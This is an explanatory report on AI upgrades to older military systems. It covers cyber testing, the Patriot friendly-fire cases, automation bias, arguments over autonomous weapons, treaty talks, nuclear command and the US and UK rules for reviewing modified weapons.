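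The rise from 30 to 50 per cent may be due to chance. If each system still had a 30 per cent chance of passing, six or more of 12 would pass about one time in eight. The office also assesses different systems each year, and survivability covers physical attacks as well as cyber ones. The figures show that serious cyber weaknesses remain common, but they do not distinguish systems modernised with AI from others.

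Some weaknesses go untested. DOT&E reports that its cyber testers were not allowed to test certain networks and subsystems. The Navy has said it does not intend to evaluate the cybersecurity of one version of its littoral combat ship with its mine-hunting equipment. It had postponed an evaluation planned for fiscal 2024 because the ship was unavailable, and an earlier test by Navy specialists was too limited to be conclusive.

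DOT&E also recommends testing software factories and their suppliers, which would suit AI code conversion because one faulty tool could affect many programs. But GAO found that cuts to the office's staff since May 2025 "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

### Does untouched code become riskier?

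Old code can become more dangerous even if nobody changes it, because AI could help enemies find its flaws faster. Suppose an enemy has 20 specialists, each of whom needs six months to search one system for flaws. Together they can search 40 systems a year, so they will probably choose fighters and missiles and ignore an old supply program. If AI cuts each search to a week, they can search about 1,000 systems a year, including the supply program.

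An enemy's ability to find flaws in old code with AI is a good reason to stop treating obscurity as protection. It is a weaker reason to rewrite everything, because the owner can use AI too and has the original source code. An enemy may have only a compiled copy, which is harder to read, or no copy at all. Engineers could first search the old program for flaws and repair the worst ones while they decide whether to translate it.

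The advantage disappears if repairs are slow. Finding a flaw in a week does little for the owner if the next software update is 18 months away, as it can be on some older aircraft. For those aircraft, testing and installing updates faster may improve security more than a better tool for finding flaws.

The argument also depends on whether an enemy can reach the code. Many systems described as isolated still exchange data with the outside world. Mechanics connect portable computers to aircraft, soldiers load updates from discs, and weapons receive radio signals. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, covering 49 assessments in fiscal 2022, called radio-frequency and other unconventional cyber threats a new and serious challenge. Shortages of people and resources limited the program's ability to imitate attacks by foreign states.

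Rewriting the code of a sealed controller with a fixed program, no radio and no maintenance port would do little for its security and could introduce translation errors. Even if software flaws become easier to find, that is little help to an enemy who cannot send the controller any data. Someone who can physically open it may not need a software flaw to damage it. Adding a network connection for future updates could make the controller less secure.

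Engineers should list every route by which data can enter an old system before deciding whether to modernise it for security. They need to update the list whenever someone adds a sensor, a radio or a maintenance computer, because the new connection may let an enemy reach flaws that have been there for decades.

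## How much human control should an upgraded weapon keep?

An AI upgrade can change who decides to fire an old weapon, even when its purpose is only to help the crew see or aim. Imagine an old warship with a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Its designers can divide the decision between crew and computer in three ways:

- A person approves each engagement. The computer finds a missile and aims the gun, which does not fire until an operator presses a button.
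- A person can stop an engagement. The gun fires by itself unless the operator cancels in time.
- A person sets limits beforehand. The captain might let the gun fire for the next 20 minutes at anything that approaches the ship below 50 metres and faster than 200 metres a second.

Engineers call an operator who approves each shot "in the loop" and one who can only cancel shots "on the loop". If the operator is distracted, a gun that needs approval holds its fire, but a gun that fires unless cancelled will shoot. A weapon that waits for approval is semi-autonomous. One that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator is autonomous, even if somebody is watching.

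### Automatic modes older than modern AI

The US Navy has used Phalanx, a fast-firing gun that can find, track and shoot at missiles by itself, since 1980. Crews of ships with the Aegis combat system can also set rules in advance for which targets it may engage automatically. Neither system needed machine learning to do this. In February 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse radar, and several rounds hit the battleship.

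The Patriot air-defence system has had two modes of control from the start. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator halts it. *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains both modes and was written by Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where a computer is far more likely to mistake one object for another. In 1984, the Army therefore told its first Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. But crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step. After that war, the Army was very confident in Patriot, and it then reduced its crews'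 training and experience.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a US Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

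The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, but that includes the interceptor's flight. The British figure is probably the most reliable, since the inquiry had witness statements from both countries. The inquiry also concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing.

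Commanders then put Patriot launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone readied a launcher, which was meant to give people another chance to check before firing.

In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer in charge at a battalion command post ordered launchers to be made ready, but did not intend to fire. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The jet's pilot was killed. US Central Command's investigation concluded that two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, as Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*.

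Requiring human approval to fire might have saved the F/A-18's pilot, because nobody had knowingly ordered a shot. It would have been less likely to save the Tornado's crew because, according to the British account, people believed what the computer showed them and decided to fire.

The British board blamed a combination of faults:

- Patriot's computer used a very broad description of anti-radiation missiles, based on types from all over the world and not on those Iraq had.
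- The rules of engagement did not protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.
- The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked one set of identification codes.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit did not show.
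- The planners who wrote the return procedures had not taken the Patriot positions into account.

US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But a US Army board concluded that crews with so little training should not have been operating such a deadly weapon, according to Hawley. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command post for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army taught them.

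The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for this war. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The units mistakenly shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Because there were so few real missiles, even this low error rate meant that 18 per cent of all engagements were errors. The same arithmetic explains why healthy pumps set off most of the maintenance alarms.

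After the second shoot-down, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This could have been dangerous if more ballistic missiles had come, but none did. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. The Army also changed the software, added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. The British recommended that aircrews check their identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit display a warning for every kind of failure in that equipment.

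These changes did not solve the problem. In a 2006 test of software written partly to prevent another such accident, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. In 2017 he reported that they continued to happen in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Similar errors happen with other systems. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down a Super Hornet that was mistaken for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

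### Why a person's approval may mean little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Hawley found it in the Patriot crews but traced it to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) supports him. Twelve years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had weakened the crews' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

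Controlled experiments with serving soldiers are scarce, so most measurements come from civilians. In one such experiment, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants images marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to decide from memory whether to fire a drone's missile at one of them. A robot then gave its advice, and participants could change their decision. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random. When it disagreed, participants changed their decision more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

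The participants had no training and risked nothing, so trained crews might do better, although the Patriot crews' training made their bias worse.

Knowing a little about AI may not help people judge when to trust it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with slightly more tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave in the same way, a one-day course on a new AI sight could do harm by making them trust it too much. However, this was an online survey experiment, so participants were not making urgent decisions with their lives at risk.

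An armed force could measure the bias directly by planting false targets in exercises. Suppose the computer misidentifies 100 friendly aircraft over many exercises and the operators reject 15 of those errors. Requiring human approval would then have reduced the number of mistaken shots from 100 to 85, which is far less protection than "human in the loop" suggests. The force would do better to find this out before it installs the upgrade.

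### Arguments for letting the weapon decide

The argument from speed has three premises. Some attacks are too fast or too numerous for people to assess, people will die if the weapon holds fire, and the machine can tell attackers from everything else well enough. If all three are true, the machine should be allowed to fire.

There is little doubt that an operator can be too slow to approve every shot against a mass attack. A missile that appears 15 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second, arrives in 50 seconds. If the operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, he can deal with five missiles in that time. If twelve arrive together, he can't approve shots at the other seven. If the system instead fires unless he vetoes the shot, he has about four seconds to consider each one. Even Hawley, who had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992, accepts a high level of automation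 against mass attacks.

The last premise did not hold for Patriot, whose computer's judgement was good enough when the sky was full of enemy missiles but not when it was full of friendly aircraft. The argument therefore supports an automatic mode that a crew turns on when a mass attack is expected, in an area cleared of friendly aircraft, and turns off afterwards. It gives little support to automatic attacks on vehicles or people, where the attacker can usually choose when to strike and take longer to decide.

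If jamming cuts the link to a drone, nobody can approve an attack, so the drone is wasted unless it can continue on its own. An operator can still choose the target before the link fails, as with the guidance kits that steer a drone through the last few hundred metres. Jamming is therefore a good reason to let a weapon finish an attack that a person has chosen, but a weaker reason to let it look for new targets. A drone flying at 40 metres a second covers 24 kilometres in ten minutes, and by then the operator may know nothing about what is below it. The Patriot crew in Kuwait also had poor communications, which the British board counted among the causes of the accident.

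Supporters of autonomy also claim that machines will make fewer mistakes because they do not panic or tire. Russia told delegates in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States made a similar case in a 2018 working paper on humanitarian benefits.

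People make terrible mistakes. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

There is no published comparison of human and machine errors on the same realistic targets. Even a low average error rate for the machine would not settle the question, because every copy of a model has the same faults. Software can also provide some of the gain in accuracy without giving the weapon more freedom to fire. On the Vincennes, for example, it could have warned the crew that the aircraft was climbing, or blocked the launch until somebody had checked.

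### Arguments for keeping the decision human

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that a person must make these judgements because they depend on context that no sensor records.

A common argument is that a commander can make the judgements the law requires in advance. An officer who orders an automatic gun to defend an empty stretch of sea for 20 minutes has already judged that almost anything it hits will be a missile. I don't think this evades the law, but the judgement holds only while the situation stays the same. Over a town, where a bus may arrive at any moment, it could be out of date before the weapon fires. Proposals for regulation therefore often limit where and for how long a weapon can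 operate, and what types of target it can attack.

It may also be harder to hold anyone accountable for what an autonomous weapon does. A soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian can go to prison, but if an autonomous weapon kills a civilian and nobody intended it, a prosecutor may find no one with the necessary guilty mind. States that see no need for new law reply that the state remains responsible and that commanders are accountable for the weapons they use. The 2003 cases offer little encouragement to either side. In the Tornado case, people fired the missile, but investigators found nobody negligent. When a human makes the decision, it is easier to name someone, but that person may not have had much control over the outcome.

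The dignity objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon. It holds that a person should be killed only by another person who recognises what he is doing, and that a machine matching people to a pattern cannot recognise this. Sceptics reply that an artillery shell recognises nobody either, and that victims are no better off because a human decided to kill them. Defenders answer that somebody at least chose where to aim the shell. The disagreement is partly about moral outlook, and no test can settle it. The objection applies most strongly to weapons that target people and less clearly to those that attack tanks, which have crews inside. It does not apply to a gun that shoots at missiles.

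The most important worry with old equipment is that a series of upgrades could remove the human decision without anyone choosing to remove it. Engineers might first give the warship's gun software that highlights missiles, then software that ranks them, then automatic aiming. A later update might make the gun fire unless the operator cancels, leaving someone who once found, judged and shot at each target only watching a screen. Each step looks small because reviewers compare each version with the previous one.

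Hawley writes that over 25 years Patriot's crews went "by degrees" from controlling the system to supervising it, while the Army kept assessing them as though they still worked it by hand. Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its rules require. This argument counters a possible defence of gradual upgrades, that officials authorised every change and the crew could always intervene.

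A fairly easy precaution would be to list every decision that people make with the original weapon and check the list after each upgrade. If a decision has moved to the computer, a named official would have to approve the change. The crew should also keep enough time, information and practice to be able to refuse a shot. An upgraded weapon should normally still require human approval for every engagement when there is time to get it. Automatic fire is easiest to justify against missiles, for a limited period and in a limited area.

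### What states have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in its own policy, but opposes a binding treaty. Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Neither phrase commits a government to having a person approve each shot. Russia goes further and wants each state to choose its own forms of control.

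China has supported a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons, but a 2018 paper it submitted to the talks describes them very narrowly. To count as unacceptable, a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once started and able to learn beyond human expectations, so an old missile launcher with a new AI computer and an off switch would not qualify. In September 2026 China told the conference's preparatory meeting that it supported developing rules within the convention.

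The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict all others. In his 2023 *New Agenda for Peace*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The coalition counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

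The *Rolling text* (2025), an expert group's draft of possible elements of an agreement, shows how new rules might treat weapons already in service. It covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening in those tasks, even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand. Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode seem to fit this definition, though the draft leaves room to exclude some types later.

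Under the draft, states should review any modification to an existing autonomous weapon that significantly affects how it identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. They should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters through real-time learning, which could matter for a ship's radar that retrains itself at sea. But the series of small upgrades described above could escape the review requirement if no single upgrade has a significant effect. The requirement also would not cover the first few upgrades to an old manual gun, because the gun is not yet an autonomous weapon.

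The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Russia and the United States had insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version keeps the requirement for human judgement and control but drops references to design and development, predictability, reliability and ethics, so the clause on modifications may have been changed or removed. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

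On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The CCW committee chair, Elmer Schialer of Peru, had proposed 15 days of treaty negotiations in each of the next two years.

The CCW's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument over two years, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts can recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons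 regulation* (2026). The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

Russia led the opposition, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. The article lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also says that European and NATO states were open to a new protocol. Their positions may therefore have been less firm than either description suggests. For an armed force planning an upgrade now, this means that a new CCW treaty is unlikely to be binding before 2029. The existing law of war applies in the meantime.

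### Nuclear weapons

The case for human control is strongest for nuclear weapons, because one mistaken launch could start a war that kills millions. Nuclear command also depends on very old equipment. Until 2019, the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that carries nuclear messages. Modernisation is necessary, and AI could help with maintenance or with translating old code without having any role in launch decisions.

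In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would be much larger and reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right. The system had probably registered sunlight on clouds as rocket exhaust. If the response had been automatic, the satellite warning would have triggered it without anyone checking whether the attack was plausible.

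The US *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political promises that other governments cannot easily verify.

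Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the checking of messages from commanders or the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. The section does not provide for penalties or inspections.

A rule about the final decision also leaves much of the risk unaddressed. A president might have less than ten minutes to respond to a reported attack. If an AI program has combined the radar and satellite data into one high-confidence warning, the president, like the Patriot crew, will have little else to base a decision on. Upgraded warning systems should therefore show the separate sensor readings and keep at least one source that does not pass through the same model.

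### Can a supplier set the limits?

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out over who should decide how the military uses AI. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians.

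The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. Officials said that they did not intend to use them for either purpose, that existing law and policy set the limits, and that a private company should have no veto over military operations. In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. In early rulings, a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

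Both sides had a reasonable concern. The supplier may know better than anyone how its model fails. But a force that builds the model into a weapon with 20 years of service ahead needs to know that the model will still work, and on what terms, after the company changes its policy or owner. The parties can settle some of this before installation, for example by agreeing that the force keeps a frozen copy of the model on its own computers. Even so, a contract gives the public little protection, because it is usually secret and binds only one supplier. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that accepted all lawful uses, while saying that its terms contained similar limits.

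## Which reviews must an AI upgrade pass?

An AI upgrade has to pass official reviews, each with its own trigger, in addition to the safety engineering described earlier and any limits in its supplier's contract. In the United States, using AI to write code is subject to the Pentagon's software rules. Letting a weapon choose and attack targets by itself can require approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials. Buying or modifying a weapon triggers a legal review. An upgrade made in small steps can change a weapon a great deal while triggering few of these reviews.

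### When AI writes the code

The Department of War's Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), sets the Pentagon's rules for AI-written code and took effect on 8 September 2026. It covers nearly all Pentagon software, from office programs to the software inside weapons. Developers must treat code from an AI model as "unverified input" and remain accountable for it. They must review it for security flaws, safety problems, subtle bugs and possible copyright infringement. A person must approve any AI change to a function critical to security or safety.

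Tests written by AI need the same review, since a model may repeat its own misreading of the old program in the test.

Programmers may put non-public code only into officially approved AI services that run on Pentagon systems. The supplier must guarantee by contract that it will not use the government's data to train outside models. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test software. If engineers found that one version of a model often made the byte-shifting error described earlier, they could use these records to find other programs written or tested with it.

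Human approval takes time. A reviewer who read 200 lines an hour would need 560 hours, or 14 working weeks, to read a translation as long as Intel's version of libgit2. The instruction lets teams match the review to the risk, so a person has to approve only the AI changes to critical functions. But somebody has to decide which functions are critical, and a routine that converts feet to metres may look harmless even if a guidance program uses the result.

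The instruction requires no special test for translated code, such as running it beside the old program. A reviewer who looks for flaws in the new code may not notice that the AI left out a function, as it left out the approval emails in the shopping-mall project. A buyer who wants proof that the new code behaves like the old code should therefore require it in the contract.

The instruction also covers AI that becomes part of the finished product. Teams must set measurable performance benchmarks for it, check that it meets them before deployment and keep monitoring it in use. They choose the benchmarks themselves, guided by Pentagon policy and industry standards. The rules don't apply to software funded from research and prototype budgets until it moves into a purchasing programme or operational use. Offices can also apply for exceptions.

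### When a weapon needs senior approval

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It neither bans such weapons nor requires a human "in the loop". The think tank CSIS made the same point about the previous version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

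Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets and choose when to fire, as long as an operator has selected the target or a "specific target group". A particular formation of tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. A gun is therefore semi-autonomous if the gunner marks four tanks on a road as its targets, but autonomous if he sets it to fire at any T-72 it detects.

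Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior approval. Nor do autonomous weapons with these uses:

- defending bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, if an operator can intervene and the weapon selects only objects as targets;
- defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under the same supervision and again only against objects;
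- using non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Phalanx, the Navy's automatic anti-missile gun, appears to fit the exemption for weapons that defend crewed ships. The directive does not apply at all to unarmed platforms, mines or cyber operations.

Any other autonomous weapon needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before it enters service, it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that operators can exercise appropriate judgement, that the weapon stays within its intended time and area, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The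 deputy secretary can waive the process if there is an urgent military need.

An upgrade that makes an ordinary weapon autonomous needs the full review unless the weapon's use is exempt. An autonomous weapon that has already passed review needs another if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved".

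This wording usefully compares the upgraded weapon with the one officials approved, so ten small changes should count together. Suppose they approved a weapon that mistakes 10 in every 1,000 civilian vehicles for military ones, and each of ten updates raises that rate by a tenth. Each increase looks small, but together they bring the rate to about 26 in 1,000.

This rule is weak because the directive does not define "substantially", and nobody has to add up the changes on a schedule. The armed service that owns the weapon has to notice when the weapon has changed too much for its existing approval and submit it for review again. A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service asks. Weapons that were always exempt have no approved version to compare with.

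The directive also requires tests after later changes, to confirm that the changes have not weakened critical safety features. This applies to semi-autonomous weapons too, so an upgrade that does not need senior approval can still need new tests. The Pentagon's operational test office decides how much retesting to order.

### Was the directive revised in 2026?

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version by early December, although it could have issued one without making it public. The January 2023 version, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed as the latest in March, therefore remains the best guide to the rules.

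CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had no fixed revision cycle before the annual review. Yearly reviews could help officials keep up with technology, but officials could also use them to loosen the rules each year. Trump's memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but it also demands that AI be reliable and controllable.

Clearer categories would be one useful revision. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised ones. The difference determines which rules apply, because an operator who only supervises has not selected the target.

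The Pentagon's unpublished April revision of its targeting doctrine makes the distinction more pressing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg story, reports that the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes a possible future. But a weapon in which AI initiates actions while a human monitors would probably count as autonomous under the 2023 directive.

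### What the lawyers examine

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty begins while a state is studying or developing the weapon. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires similar legal reviews. Directive 3000.09 applies them to the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so lawyers should see many upgrades that never reach the senior officials.

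Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target. An old machine gun would normally pass easily. Once AI helps to aim it, the lawyers also need to know how often the AI is wrong. If the AI mistakes 1 in 100 civilian trucks for military ones in open desert, but 1 in 10 in a town, they might approve the gun for the desert and forbid its use in towns. If engineers had tested it only in the desert, the lawyers would have no basis for a decision about towns.

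Article 36 does not specify when a modification turns an old weapon into a new one. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews advises states to review an existing weapon if a modification alters its function, and to repeat the review of a weapon that has already passed if it is later modified. The guide is not binding, but it gives lawyers a good reason to ask for a review when a service claims that an upgrade has not created a new weapon.

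Retraining is an awkward case because it can change what a system does without changing any code, as with the Aegis radar model. If a weapon received a new model every day and each legal review took ten days, the reviewed model would be about ten versions old by the time its review finished.

One solution is for lawyers to approve a range of behaviour instead of a single version. They could approve the model together with a fixed set of test images and an error limit, such as no more than 1 in 100 civilian trucks misidentified. Engineers could then install any retrained version that passed the test. They would return to the lawyers if a version failed or commanders wanted to use the weapon somewhere new. This would not work for a weapon that keeps learning in combat, because its behaviour could change before anyone had tested the new behaviour.

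Outsiders can seldom check the results of these reviews. Article 36 does not require states to publish them, and most do not. The Pentagon will not discuss the Directive 3000.09 review of any particular weapon, a spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### Britain and the European Union

Britain is a party to the protocol, so international law requires it to review its weapons. Britain also has a general rulebook for military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, whose November 2024 version requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove. The rulebook applies to far more systems than Directive 3000.09 because it covers AI throughout defence, whether or not it is used in a weapon that selects targets. Projects must assess their ethical risks, and each major part of the Ministry of Defence has a senior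 officer responsible for its AI.

A British team would therefore have to consider the risks as soon as it added AI to an old weapon, even if the AI only improved the picture on a screen. But the rulebook is internal policy, which the ministry can change without a parliamentary vote, and teams can treat a broad duty to assess risk as a form-filling exercise. The American directive is narrower, but named officials must approve the weapons it covers.

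The European Union's AI Act, its main law on AI, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so if a company sold the same vehicle-recognition software to an army and a police force, the police version could fall under the act. An AI gun sight made only for an army would not, but EU members would still have to review the weapon's legality because they are all parties to Additional Protocol I.

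### Four upgrades to an old turret

In a hypothetical example, the US Army upgrades an armoured vehicle four times over ten years, and AI writes some of the code each time. The vehicle has an old gun turret that a gunner aims through a camera. Instruction 8430.01 covers all four upgrades. Which other reviews apply depends on what each upgrade does.

**Better detection.** New software draws boxes around vehicles and people on the gunner's screen. The directive treats finding and identifying possible targets as semi-autonomous functions, so the upgrade needs no senior approval. Lawyers should review it as a modification, but the Army might describe it as a better camera rather than a change to the weapon.

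With **automatic tracking**, the gunner selects a truck and the turret keeps the gun pointed at it. The gunner still chooses the target, so the weapon remains semi-autonomous. Safety engineers will worry more about this upgrade than the first, because software now moves a heavy gun. A person must approve any AI-written change to the code that stops the gun from swinging into a soldier.

In a target recommendation upgrade, the computer ranks the vehicles it detects and suggests which to shoot first. The gunner decides, so the turret is still formally semi-autonomous. But if the gunner has four seconds and accepts nearly every suggestion, the computer in practice chooses most of the targets. The directive requires training and a display that support good judgement, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how often operators may accept the computer's suggestions.

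The recommendations might also come from a separate program on the Army's network, which the directive might not cover because it applies only to weapon systems. CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the whole chain of software and people behind a strike should count as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but it could bring much ordinary command software into a slow review.

If the turret fires automatically, the reviews it must pass depend on who selects the target and what the target is. If the gunner selects one truck and the computer only picks the moment to shoot, the turret is still semi-autonomous. If it fires by itself at drones attacking the vehicle and the gunner can stop it, it is autonomous but probably exempt from senior approval. If it selects and fires at trucks on a road by itself, it needs senior approval before formal development and again before it enters service.

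| Upgrade | Who selects the target | Senior approval | Legal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Gunner | No | Yes, unless the Army treats it as only a sensor |
| Tracking | Gunner | No | Yes |
| Recommendation | Gunner, from the computer's suggestions | No | Yes, but easy to miss if the software is separate |
| Automatic fire at a chosen truck | Gunner | No | Yes |
| Automatic fire at attacking drones | Turret | No, if the gunner can intervene | Yes |
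| Automatic fire at trucks it finds | Turret | Yes, twice | Yes |

The most dangerous gap is between the last two rows. A turret that shoots drones by itself already has the cameras, motors and firing software it needs to shoot trucks, so a later update might do no more than add trucks to its list of permitted targets. The directive requires senior approval for that change, and it forbids commanders from using an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval. But the engineers who edit the list have to realise that changing a few lines of data puts the turret in another category.

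A series of small changes could also bypass legal review. If the Army calls the first upgrade a sensor and each later one a minor improvement, perhaps nobody will compare the finished turret with the gun that lawyers originally approved. The list of human decisions suggested earlier would help if it also recorded the targets and places that the original review allowed.

### Who is left to check?

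The Pentagon now has fewer people to carry out these rules. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. The office still sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and has to direct retests after upgrades. Those retests will become more frequent as models change more often.

Automation could make up for some of the loss. Under Instruction 8430.01, the office's testers are to accept validated automated results as evidence if they reflect real operations closely enough. But somebody has to validate those results, and a small test office that relies on contractors' results could easily pass faulty code, as the developers' own checks did in Hassnain's re-test.

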